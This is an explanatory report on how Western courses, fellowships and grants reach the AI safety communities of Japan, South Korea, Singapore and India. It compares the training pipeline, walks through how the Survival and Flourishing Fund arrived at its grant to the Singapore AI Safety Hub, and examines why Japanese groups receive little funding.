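# Western funding, fellowships and courses in the AI safety communities of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

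## The four communities and the support they draw on

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through its own behaviour or through misuse. Technical researchers test what a model can do, look inside it to see how it reaches its answers, and search for training methods that make it behave as its designers intended. The rest of the work concerns governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that apply to such systems. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that runs widely used introductory courses, counts "only a few thousand people" in the field.

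Most of the field's employers, funders and training programmes are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, largely because the leading AI companies were there first. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest outside funder of AI safety work, is also in San Francisco. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, began in Atlanta and moved to the Bay Area, closer to its donors.

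Shared offices attract newcomers. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches its technical course at the London Initiative for Safe AI, whose other tenants include BlueDot, the model-testing organisation Apollo Research and several more training programmes. ARENA advertises the chance to talk and work with these organisations as a benefit of the course. FAR.Labs is a similar shared office in Berkeley, listed in *In-person AI safety communities*, Alignment Ecosystem Development's worldwide directory of groups.

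Someone in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore or Bangalore has far less of this nearby. The small communities there rely on field-building from abroad, which means work that brings people, money and institutions into a research field.

### Who is active in each country

Japan's community is the best documented. Gatherings started in 2018 and became regular after AI Safety Tokyo formed in January 2023, according to Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of that group, in *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* (2026). AI Safety Tokyo holds a monthly study group, and the AI Alignment Network runs monthly panel talks for researchers. Shiba AI Lab, with about 35 researchers, does technical work and has presented at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. Koskinen counts a further 25 or so independent researchers and about 25 part-time volunteers in student chapters, hackathons and translation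 projects. Including the boards of the smaller groups, the total is roughly a hundred people, some of them probably counted twice. They hold about 80 events in a year, but hardly any earn a living from the work. Koskinen estimates that the whole country has 2.5 full-time jobs outside the government's AI safety institute (AISI), and a funding gap of $2.1 million. Koskinen is seeking funding and says so, which makes the estimate of need less reliable than the list of groups.

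In South Korea the state and industry lead. The national institute, Korea AISI, opened in November 2024, according to its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and institutes joined a research consortium, including Naver, Kakao and Seoul National University (The Korea Times, 2024). Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reported that the institute's budget would rise sharply in 2026. Much of the visible activity in 2026 took place in one week of July. Nearly 200 people attended a one-day research meeting in Seoul, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) by FAR.AI, the Berkeley non-profit behind FAR.Labs. The meeting's programme committee included Kimin Lee of KAIST, a leading Korean science university. ETRI and the AI Safety Institute's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* followed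 over the next two days. The science ministry hosted it, and the partners included AIM Intelligence, a Korean company that sells AI security tools. AIM's clients include Woori Bank and the telecoms operator LG Uplus, according to KoreaTechDesk.

A volunteer community like Tokyo's is much harder to find in Korea. Elsewhere, such groups often grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Nelson, an embassy employee in Seoul, called the movement's Korean branch "nascent" in about 2023, and Nelson's own work there concerned charitable giving.

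Singapore's community centres on the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a co-working and events space that opened in the mid-2020s and has received Western grants. Its launch party drew 112 people and included talks by five members, from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI. At least four of those organisations began in the United States or Europe, so the hub's early members lived in Singapore but worked largely for foreign employers. SASH also co-hosted BlueDot Impact's first community event in the city, the *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, which drew 91 people. Singapore Management University has a student group, which Alignment Ecosystem Development rated "semi-active" in May 2026, compared with "very active" for SASH. The government has its own AISI.

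India's groups are newer, and volunteers and students run them. AI Safety India still called itself "a new initiative" when it advertised its course *Fundamentals of Safe AI*. Its founder, Aditya Raj, is a fellow of SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors. In May 2026 Alignment Ecosystem Development listed the group as active, along with a student group at the engineering university BITS Pilani. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, an online gathering of Indian groups on 4 February 2026, drew 107 registrations. This is the closest figure to a national head-count, but registering is weak evidence that someone does any AI safety work.

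The organisers timed that event to precede the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how this series of government summits shifted its focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the technology's real-world impact. The Delhi working groups covered topics such as inclusion, human capital and wider access to AI resources. Indian groups that use reading material from London and Berkeley therefore work alongside a government with different concerns.

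### The pipeline from first course to paid work

In all four countries, the imported route into AI safety runs from an introductory course to technical training, then a fellowship, then a grant or a job. People in the field call it the pipeline. Few people pass through every stage, and some go straight to the fellowship.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a typical introductory course. In each of six units, a participant reads and writes for two or three hours, then joins about eight others on Zoom for a facilitated two-hour discussion. BlueDot runs groups across time zones and lets local groups teach its curriculum. During the course, its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to fellowship leads and hiring managers. BlueDot names eight programmes as next steps. Seven are centred in the Bay Area or England, and the eighth, SPAR, is remote.

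Technical courses teach interested programmers to run experiments. At ARENA, participants build a small language model, practise reinforcement learning (training by reward), write tests for existing models and finish with a week-long project. ARENA admits about 30 people per round, after a written form, a coding test and an interview. For people who cannot travel for a course, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches parts of the same material on Saturdays in Asia-Pacific cities. In *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, TARA's founder listed six cities for early 2026, including Tokyo and Singapore but none in South Korea or India.

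A fellowship is the first stage at which a participant does original research. The best known is MATS, which places fellows in Berkeley and London with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants apply to "streams", each of which a mentor organises around a research agenda. Fellows have their own projects, but work within a set of questions that someone else has chosen. About 80 per cent of those who apply for an extension of six or twelve months get one. MATS encourages them to spend it in Berkeley, London or Washington, though they may work remotely if their mentor agrees.

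The next step is paid work. The large employers are abroad, so someone who wants to stay in Japan or India will more often need a grant. BlueDot Impact, for instance, offers up to $20,000 for a small project and $20,000 to $200,000 for leaving a job or starting an organisation.

| Stage | Time | English | Visa | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course (BlueDot Impact) | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | Reading, writing and live discussion | None | Free |
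| Technical training abroad (ARENA) | Four to five weeks in London | Interview, then daily work in pairs | Entry to the UK; ARENA pays visa costs | No stipend; travel, housing and meals free |
| Technical training at home (TARA) | 14 Saturdays | Online teaching and work in pairs | None | Free, with lunch and computing credits |
| Fellowship (MATS) | 12 weeks at 40 hours | Written application, research and a final presentation | J-1 visa for the US through MATS; no visa support for London | $19,200 stipend, plus travel and housing |
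| Western grant (Koskinen) | 50 to 200 hours to win one | Written proposals | None for work at home | A lawful way to receive foreign funds |
| Job abroad | Full-time | Working fluency | Work visa | Salary |

The sacrifice required of participants increases most between the introductory course and technical training. An employed engineer in Seoul or Bangalore can take the BlueDot course in the evenings, but ARENA requires a month or more of unpaid time off work. Neither South Korea nor India has a TARA group, so the alternative is to study the published exercises alone.

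English matters more at each step. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of an application unless a form expressly allows it, and may disqualify those who do. This rule is a greater disadvantage to an applicant from Osaka who normally has a model tidy up their English than to a native speaker. Koskinen reports that language also divides the community within Japan, where people have mixed levels of English and Japanese, and that TARA's Tokyo group has trouble recruiting because there are few English-speaking student groups.

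Money is no obstacle at the start and is plentiful in the middle. The twelve-week MATS stipend is nearly half of the $40,000 that Koskinen gives as the average yearly salary of a mid-career researcher in Japan, and housing is provided as well. Funding then runs short for anyone who goes home.

### Seeding or recruitment

Observers can read this arrangement as seeding or as recruitment. On the seeding reading, foreign courses and grants get a community started, and its members go on to build institutions that choose their own questions. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for local offices along these lines, saying that they help founders start organisations at home, which creates jobs in the city and strengthens the local community. It also warns that a movement based in one place tends towards groupthink, and notes that British and Bay Area researchers already have different priorities.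 On the recruitment reading, the same programmes select the most able people in each country, train them at someone else's expense and move them to Berkeley, San Francisco or London.

The two readings predict different outcomes. If seeding is happening, paid AI safety jobs should appear in the four countries, many of them created by former participants. Groups should come to draw on several funders, some of them domestic, and be able to survive the loss of any single foreign grant. Many of those who trained abroad should return. Most importantly, local agendas should emerge, meaning research questions that people based in the country choose and pursue there without depending on one foreign funder or programme.

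The main sign of recruitment would be that most alumni from these countries lived near a fellowship's offices several years after completing it. The groups they left would keep losing organisers and would not progress beyond teaching beginners, because the strongest members of each cohort would leave before they could mentor the next. Researchers who stayed home would follow the agendas of mentors abroad, and their work would end when their stipends ended.

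MATS reports that 75 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and BlueDot Impact reports that a quarter of its graduates find what it calls impactful roles within six months. Neither figure shows whether these people work in Asia or the West.

Western programs can both build local communities and draw people away from them. For example, a program may send nine people abroad while a tenth stays and founds the only group in the city. Introductory courses may help local communities start, while fellowships may recruit people to work abroad. The effect may also change over time, since someone who seems lost to India two years after a fellowship may return in the eighth year with money and contacts.

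Some outcomes fit neither reading. SASH's first speakers had stayed in Singapore or moved there, but they worked for organisations that mostly began elsewhere, so many of their research questions may not have been local. Koskinen personally knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did independent research for six months, found no funding and left the field. Some people lost to the field this way had already been through MATS or ARENA. It is also hard to tell whether a fellowship caused someone to leave their country, because they might have left anyway. Engineers were moving from India to California long before anyone offered them AI safety fellowships.

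## How Western grants reach groups in Asia

Western donors can fund a group in Tokyo or Bangalore directly, or fund an organisation in Berkeley or London that then works in Asia. The grant holder usually hires the staff and chooses the projects, so the funding route affects whether a local community can build its own institutions. The best-documented example of direct funding is a $336,000 grant recommended in 2025 for SASH, the Singapore hub.

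### The main routes

Coefficient Giving usually makes large grants, and it invites applications through calls for proposals. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to people in any country. For a first grant, the funder typically preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and it suggested that people with smaller projects try other funders first. Organisations that US law does not recognise as charities face extra checks, and a country's own rules on foreign money can add delay. Under India's strict Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, a non-profit needs registration or permission from the home ministry before it accepts donations from abroad.

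Another of the funder's programmes suits volunteer groups better. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, published under the funder's old name, Open Philanthropy, covers training, mentoring, events and local groups. Individuals and people with part-time projects may apply.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The grants it recommended in 2024 and 2025 ranged from $5,000 to about $2 million.

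EA Funds, a set of charitable funds within the effective altruism movement, makes smaller grants. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000. In 2026 EA Funds closed it and announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. The new fund plans to accept applications all year, including from individuals and brand-new organisations. It began with only about $1 million, but its staff are trying to raise more.

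Manifund is a website where people post public proposals. It also supports regranting, in which a donor gives a lump sum to a person, called a regrantor, to divide among smaller recipients. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, each regrantor decides independently and money can go out within days. TARA and a similar course in Singapore started through proposals on Manifund.

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, sought $60,000 through Manifund for work at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. This was a request for money, so it does not count as a grant. The group planned a 55-minute session at which ministers and senior officials would discuss how governments could coordinate in an AI emergency, such as deepfake fraud or a cross-border cyberattack. Two or three private calls and a short confidential memo would follow. Stuart Russell of the University of California,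 Berkeley, was to give the keynote, and the other two confirmed speakers held official posts in Singapore and Tajikistan. AI Safety Asia budgeted $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overheads. The budget had no line for an Indian group, though the event was in New Delhi. AI Safety Asia defined success as three or four proposals under joint development with governments or institutions, at least one backed by a senior decision-maker.

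A newer source is Astralis Foundation's call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which in autumn 2026 offered about $10 million, only for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The foundation names Japan, South Korea and Singapore among its examples of middle powers. It does not name India, but says it has no fixed list. Applications closed on 23 October, and the foundation expected to take up to eight weeks to decide, so some decisions may still be pending.

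In the last route, a Western organisation receives a grant at home and spends part of it on an event, a course or an office in Asia, without paying an Asian group. FAR.AI's workshop in Seoul and BlueDot Impact's meet-up in Singapore are examples of this approach, regardless of exactly how they were funded.

### How SFF arrived at $336,000

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first needs a backer. According to the fund's guide, *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people called speculators each have a budget, typically $400,000, from which they can approve early payments called speculation grants. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators. A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round, and SFF reports that over 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. SASH's speculation grant was $30,000.

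SFF gives speculators a reason to choose grants well. It deducts each grant from the speculator's budget and later adds back an amount that depends on how highly the full panel values the grant. In SFF's worked example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an institute, which leaves $150,000. The panel values that grant at $33,000 on its own scale. Tallinn has decided to add back three times that value, so Alice's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000. Alice can use the budget only to recommend further grants.

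The full round, which comes next, had twelve evaluators in 2025, called recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six were on a main track, three on a fairness track about using AI to help people who have little power, and three on a freedom track about preventing AI from concentrating authority. All twelve could assess every eligible application.

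Each recommender gives an application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. For example, a recommender might rate the first $100,000 for a shared office very highly because it would pay the rent, and rate the third $100,000 much lower. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each. Software uses all the curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

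For SASH, this process produced $192,000 from the main track, $29,000 from the fairness track and nothing from the freedom track. A further $116,000 came from a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's. These amounts add up to $337,000, but the published total is $336,000 because SFF rounds its figures.

SFF designs its process so that one excited recommender can be enough to get a project funded. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 recipients received nothing from the averaged recommender, whereas SASH received the tenth-largest amount from it. This suggests that several people on the panel thought fairly well of SASH, though one very enthusiastic recommender could also have pulled up the average. SFF's announcement does not include the individual recommenders' curves, which would show which explanation is correct.

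The $336,000 included SASH's $30,000 speculation grant. SFF subtracts an applicant's speculation grant from its final recommendation and recommends any remainder as a further grant, which for SASH was $306,000. Of this, $36,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would give one dollar for every dollar that SASH raised from other donors by 31 March 2026. The remaining $270,000 had no such condition. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge got a boost in the evaluation. SFF warns that some recommendations never become grants, for logistical reasons.

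SASH received 0.98 per cent of the $34.33 million round, and only a little over a third of the nearly 90 entries received more. MATS, a far larger programme, received less, at $289,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also simulated what its recommenders would have done with a bigger budget, and published the results to attract other donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists an extra $70,000 for SASH's receiving charity if the round had been $5 million larger, or an extra $170,000 if it had been $15 million larger. In either case, SASH's share would have stayed at roughly 1 per cent.

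### The charity in the middle

SASH's grant went to Impact Academy Limited, which SFF lists as the receiving charity. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity accepts a grant for a project that cannot receive it directly, keeps the accounts and answers to the donor for how the project spends the money. Sponsors commonly keep a percentage as a fee. The grant was for "general support", so SASH could decide how much to spend on rent, salaries or programmes.

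SFF requires a non-profit to have charity status or a host that has it, and an independent researcher must reach an agreement with a sponsor before applying. Charities in all four countries are eligible, since SFF excludes only countries it considers adversarial to the United States. However, SFF can routinely recommend funding for companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so a safety start-up in Seoul might have to accept stricter terms, such as committing to release its work as open source.

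Western projects also use sponsors. In the same round, the American charity Ashgro received the money for both AI Safety Camp and Alignment Ecosystem Development. Western projects can find a sponsor more easily because Ashgro and similar charities already handle many grants from the same funders. A student group in India has to find a charity that can legally take foreign money, is willing to be responsible for strangers and is acceptable to a donor on another continent.

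The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) had already listed SASH's sponsor, Impact Academy Limited, as a recipient of $72,000 in its own right.

### Direct grants in each country

SFF recommended $53.3 million across its 2024 and 2025 rounds. SASH is the only entry in either list that names one of the four countries, and it accounts for 0.6 per cent of the total. SFF planned to announce its 2026 main-round recommendations in September 2026, but they do not appear to be public as of early December.

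| Country | Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2026 | Local applicants, according to Koskinen | Very small; no figures published | Event venues |
| South Korea | 2024 and 2025 | None in SFF's lists | None | None |
| Singapore | 2025 | SASH, through Impact Academy Limited | $336,000 from SFF, including a $36,000 matching pledge | General support |
| India | 2024 and 2025 | None in SFF's lists | None | None |

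The table's entries for South Korea and India, and its lack of a larger grant for Japan, are based only on SFF's two lists. The table does not cover the grant databases of Coefficient Giving, EA Funds and Manifund, which may contain other awards. SFF's lists also give no addresses, so a researcher in Bangalore with an American sponsor could appear on them without any sign of a connection to India.

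The table leaves out Western grants to these countries that have nothing to do with AI safety. One example is *Renaissance Philanthropy — Japanese Office* (2025), a $150,000 grant from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's partner foundation. It helped an organisation that advises donors on science and technology open an office in Japan. Counting it would make Japan's AI safety community look much better funded than it is. Koskinen reports that people in that community made 20 to 25 applications in 2026, and that only the tiny ones for venue fees succeeded.

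### Grants to Western field-builders

The closest British equivalent to SASH is the London Initiative for Safe AI, the shared office where ARENA teaches. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of £1,268,000, or about $1.65 million, in March 2025 (*London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, 2025). That is almost five times SASH's award from SFF. London has many more researchers to house and some higher costs, so the gap does not prove that Singapore got too little, but SASH could not plan on the same scale with its SFF money.

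FAR.AI has received even more. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records $1.8 million over two years for FAR Futures, a programme of events and outreach. Another field-building grant in 2025 was reportedly worth $6.65 million over two years. SFF also recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in its 2025 round. Of that, $719,000 was a matching pledge of 25 cents for every dollar from other donors, so FAR.AI needed to raise nearly $2.9 million to collect it in full. It seems well able to do so, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced commitments from several funders.

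Besides the Seoul workshop, FAR.AI's work in Asia includes its first international office, which opened in Singapore in July 2026, according to *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by a research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company. There is no public breakdown of FAR.AI's grants by country. It also does technical research and runs an office in Berkeley, so neither the $1.8 million nor the $30 million measures spending in Asia.

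An established organisation can spare local groups the work of getting a grant. FAR.AI held its Seoul workshop without a Korean group having to find a sponsor, write a proposal in English or wait six to eight months for an SFF round to finish. A KAIST researcher on the programme committee also gave Korea some say in the event. But FAR.AI gets the experience of managing the grant and the credit with funders. A Korean organiser who later applies for money can point to a successful event, but not to a budget their own group has managed.

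### What funders look for

Coefficient Giving gives a lot of weight to experience. In its call for AI governance proposals, it asked whether applicants had successfully managed similar projects before. It generally preferred research at an established institution, led by someone with a record of high-quality work. General support, the kind of grant SASH received from SFF, had to meet a higher standard than funding for a specific project. Coefficient Giving discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and said that familiarity with its outlook on AI would probably improve an applicant's chances.

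These preferences are reasonable for a funder who has to give away millions of dollars and cannot visit every applicant. Together, though, they favour people who have already worked at a known organisation or completed a known fellowship. A volunteer group in Tokyo or Bangalore often has no such record and wants the money to hire its first employee and start building one.

Grant size is a further difficulty. Koskinen puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at about $60,000 a year. A group hiring two would need about $120,000, well below the smallest grant Coefficient Giving prefers to make. Low costs should make Japan attractive to donors, but they also push its groups towards smaller funds.

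Most of the work of winning a grant lies outside the application forms. Coefficient Giving advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on an initial expression of interest, and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. Koskinen estimates 50 to 200 hours for each grant won. Some of the difference probably comes from failed applications, searching for a sponsor and learning what funders want to read. People in Berkeley can learn much of what funders want by talking to previous recipients.

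Personal connections are easiest to see at SFF, because it names many of the people involved. Of the roughly 40 speculators, 18 agreed to be named. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka, long-established figures in the Bay Area's AI safety community. Soares was also a main-track recommender in 2025. The payback system also gives speculators a reason to prefer applicants whom a panel of such recommenders will recognise, though they can still choose someone unknown.

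The funders' staff also move between organisations. Lowe Lundin, who heads the new Transformative AI Fund, co-founded Impact Academy and previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation. If SASH applies to the fund, Lundin will already know its sponsor. This is not evidence of favouritism, and a grantmaker who knows Singapore may well make better grants there. None of the people named at these funders has a similarly visible link to a group in Seoul or Bangalore.

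Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform from a team that helped develop SFF's method, could strengthen or weaken this pattern. It draws its evaluators from its own network and those of participating donors. Evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, even one that has not applied, which helps groups they have heard of. But the platform also takes in applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so an unknown group could reach several donors with one proposal.

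Other rules leave room for newcomers. Coefficient Giving said it would consider people without a research record if their project was especially promising and well defined. SFF changes its recommenders from round to round and needs only one of them to be excited about a project. EA Funds argues that open applications uncover good ideas that funders would not have thought to request. It expects most of its early grants to achieve little, so it can back applicants it has never heard of. EA Funds plans to publish its first quarterly report, with breakdowns by cause and grant size, before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving is moving away from open applications, at least in AI governance, where it closed its open call and shifted staff time towards finding gaps in the field itself.

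## Why Japanese groups receive little, and the dispute over the cause

Japan's AI safety groups receive almost no grants. In August 2026, two people in that community published different explanations. Koskinen blamed a lack of money and of any Japanese organisation that could collect it from abroad. Later that month, a research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company replied that money would change little until Japan chose its own research niche.

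### What Koskinen counted

Koskinen spent about 120 hours on the finances and grant applications of Japanese organisations and independent researchers, and had also talked to roughly a third of the community. The estimates are in a public spreadsheet, and several people who knew other parts of the community helped refine them. Koskinen is an insider with a stake in the matter, but the estimates are well informed.

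| Group | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub, which explains AI risk to the public | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee |
| TARA's Tokyo course | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time post |
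| Student chapters, translators and others | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none |

AGI Hub's employee and TARA's half-time post make up 1.5 of the 2.5 full-time jobs in Koskinen's total. AGI Hub's payment of $15,000 a year is a quarter of what Koskinen says it costs to employ a mid-career researcher.

The $2.1 million gap is the difference between the budgets these groups expect for the 2027 financial year and the budgets Koskinen thinks would let them do the most good, so it partly reflects ambition. With that money, the groups could have 44 full-time employees, about 35 of them researchers. Removing the worst bottlenecks would take $426,000, but Koskinen would probably switch to another plan if only that much arrived, because it would be a bad sign for funding after 2027.

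The $2.1 million comes to about $51,000 for each of the 41.5 extra posts, less than the $60,000 that Koskinen allows for employing a researcher. At $60,000 each, the posts would cost $2.49 million. The 35 researchers alone would use up the $2.1 million, leaving nothing for support staff, rent or computing.

The shortfall of about $390,000 has several possible innocent explanations. The sums match if new employees start about two months into the year, or if support staff and junior researchers earn less than the average. Some groups may also expect other income, which the shortfall excludes by definition. Koskinen does not say which explanation applies. The speed of the expansion is more worrying than the shortfall, because groups that have hardly ever employed anyone would have to recruit, supervise and pay more than 40 people within a year.

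Koskinen also argues that Japan is good value, because an American researcher costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much. The American figure comes from browsing job advertisements, which offered $80,000 to $110,000 for entry-level research posts. Adding 30 per cent for the employer's other costs gives roughly $105,000 to $140,000, against $60,000 in Japan. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it compares entry-level researchers in America with mid-career researchers in Japan.

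The Japanese salary is the less reliable figure in the comparison. Someone who can do AI safety research in English could often earn more than the average Japanese researcher, either at a technology company in Tokyo or abroad. If a group had to pay $70,000 to keep such a person, the total cost with Koskinen's 50 per cent overhead would be $105,000, which is the bottom of the American range. The ratio also depends on a weak yen. Koskinen converts 6.5 million yen to $40,000, at just over 160 yen to the dollar. At 130 yen, an American researcher would cost only 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as a Japanese one.

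### Why applications fail

Koskinen lists, in order of prominence, the five most common reasons people gave for failed applications or for never applying. The first is time. Getting a grant can take 50 to 200 hours, spread over many months in which the applicant is also trying to do research. The second is the poor odds. People expect to need ten or more applications to find out whether anyone is interested, and earlier rejections in the community have discouraged others from trying.

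These two complaints are hard to separate. At a salary of $40,000, even 200 hours of work is worth only about $4,000. Spending that much time to get a year's pay would be reasonable if the grant were likely to come through. The hours deter people mainly because they don't expect to get the grant.

The third reason is that applicants know of few funders. Many have heard only of Coefficient Giving and the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund. Others do not know that they can apply for foreign money, sometimes because of language or culture. The fourth is that some plans are too vague, especially when a volunteer wants to go full-time and has not had time to work out the details. The last is that visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from accepting foreign grants, and Japan has had no organisation that could receive the money for them.

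Even winning a grant may not be attractive. According to Koskinen, most research grants in past years covered only six to twelve months, and some researchers decided that an ordinary company job was safer.

Most of these reasons explain why people do not apply. They explain less well why nearly all of the 20 to 25 applications submitted by people close to Koskinen failed. Those applicants had found a funder and spent the time to apply. Their plans may have been unclear, they may have faced legal obstacles, or other applicants may have been stronger. Koskinen's list comes from applicants, and funders might give different reasons.

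Bad luck is another possibility. If funders approved one application in ten, 22 independent applications would all fail about 10 per cent of the time. If they approved one in five, all 22 would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, and something about the Japanese applications would probably be putting funders off. Several applications may have come from the same few groups, which would make it more likely that all 22 failed by chance.

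### A Japanese regranting body

Koskinen proposes a Japanese regranting non-profit, which would apply to foreign funders for the whole community and then divide the money. In Koskinen's example, 20 people who each apply to five funders write 100 applications. If each person instead applied once to the non-profit, and the non-profit applied once to each funder, the total would be 25.

The example overstates the saving. The body's five applications would have to cover the plans and budgets of 20 people, so each would take much longer than an individual's. The people Koskinen knows submitted about as many applications in 2026 as the new system would require, which is far fewer than 100.

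The stronger argument is that a local body would lead to better applications. It would already know the applicants and could help them improve a vague plan. It could also learn what each funder wants and provide a lawful way to bring the money into Japan. This would address most of the barriers on Koskinen's list, though a foreign researcher might still have visa problems.

The body could also make a joint request large enough to suit Coefficient Giving, which a single small group cannot easily do. However, Coefficient Giving has discouraged new, broad organisations of this kind.

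Koskinen expects setting up the body and managing applications to cost less than 2 per cent of $2.1 million, or $42,000. That is too little to employ one person at Koskinen's own rate of $60,000, so unless the organisers found other money, they would rely on volunteers again. Pooling applications is also risky, because a funder that rejected the body would reject every group at once. And in such a small community, the people best able to judge the applications would often belong to the groups applying.

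Organisers have begun the paperwork for the body, and separate work is under way on a shared office in Tokyo. Koskinen hopes foreign funders will think of Japan when they have more to give, for instance if Anthropic lists on the stock market.

### Why Japan's AISI does not fund the groups

The other source Koskinen considers is Japan's government AI safety institute. Its budget is $56 million, according to Koskinen, and the community has tried to get some of it without success.

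The Cabinet Office (内閣府) confirms the budget figure in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan for strengthening the institute. The supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year provided ¥8.8 billion, up from ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. Filling the funding gap in Koskinen's survey would take less than 4 per cent of the new money.

However, the government has already assigned the money to particular tasks. The Cabinet Office lists methods for checking the safety of AI output in Japanese, guidelines and tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and preparations for testing the most advanced models before release. It also lists research on robots that work alongside people, which the institute is to commission from AIST, a national research organisation. The supplementary budget doesn't guarantee the same amount every year, and the Cabinet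 Office is still looking for a stable source of funding.

The funding route also suits companies. The economy ministry, METI (経済産業省), describes it in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), its plan for agent tools and tests. The Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, which passes them to IPA, the government IT agency that houses the institute. IPA then commissions private companies to make the specific products METI wants, including a guide, software tools and three datasets. METI's stated goal is to increase private investment in AI by making companies more confident about using it.

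That goal reflects a wider worry about Japan falling behind. In *AISIへの期待* (2026), a talk to the institute's industry working groups, Daichi Saito (齊藤) of the Cabinet Office put private AI investment in Japan at $0.93 billion in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. Only 27 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70 per cent of Americans. Saito also said that Japanese companies were more anxious about its risks than American or German ones. The government sees safety work as a way to get more people using AI, so a Tokyo volunteer who worries that advanced AI could escape human control is asking the institute to fund work with a different purpose.

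The institute's formal duties do not include making grants either. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), AISI Japan describes three roles: supporting the government with research and standards, acting as a national hub for AI safety, and leading international cooperation. As a hub, it collects information from industry and universities and connects organisations. The five members of its formal partnership are all public research bodies or agencies.

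Koskinen adds explanations from conversations with people at the institute and others who know it well. Reporting rules make every payment laborious, so small grants are unattractive. Many staff come through ordinary government recruitment and have little interest in the subject, and others are too busy to think about the wider field. Koskinen also says that many leaders still work as executives at large technology companies. AISI Japan confirms that its director, Akiko Murakami, has a second job, but it is at the insurance group SOMPO.

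Koskinen calls the institute's budget "overabundant", whereas the Cabinet Office blames the institute's weaknesses on a shortage of money and staff. It says the institute had mostly written guides for companies, lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools and had not managed to direct the work of the national laboratories. Both descriptions can be true, because the money grew much faster than the staff. When the ¥8.8 billion arrived, the institute had 31 people, some shared with other bodies, which works out to about $1.8 million per person. A team that small can spend its budget more easily through a few large contracts than through dozens of $60,000 grants.

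Koskinen goes slightly too far in saying that nobody outside the institute's industry partners can use the money. Under *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), METI's plan for the robotics research, AIST can sign contracts and joint research agreements with universities and research institutes as well as companies. A group like Shiba AI Lab might be able to join through a university if it wanted to work on robots.

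Some of the institute's plans are closer to the volunteers' interests. The Cabinet Office wants the institute, by the 2028 financial year, to have 100 staff and to be evaluating whether AI systems could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The plan also includes a promise to build a research community with partner organisations. Koskinen thinks winning the institute over would require a lot of personal networking, which nobody Koskinen knows will do unpaid.

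### Money or strategy first

The Tokyo engineer who replied to Koskinen agrees that money is part of the problem, but argues that it will achieve nothing in a country without a clear "field strategy". The engineer means choosing a research area that suits the country and meets a real need, producing results in it, and changing direction as the research develops.

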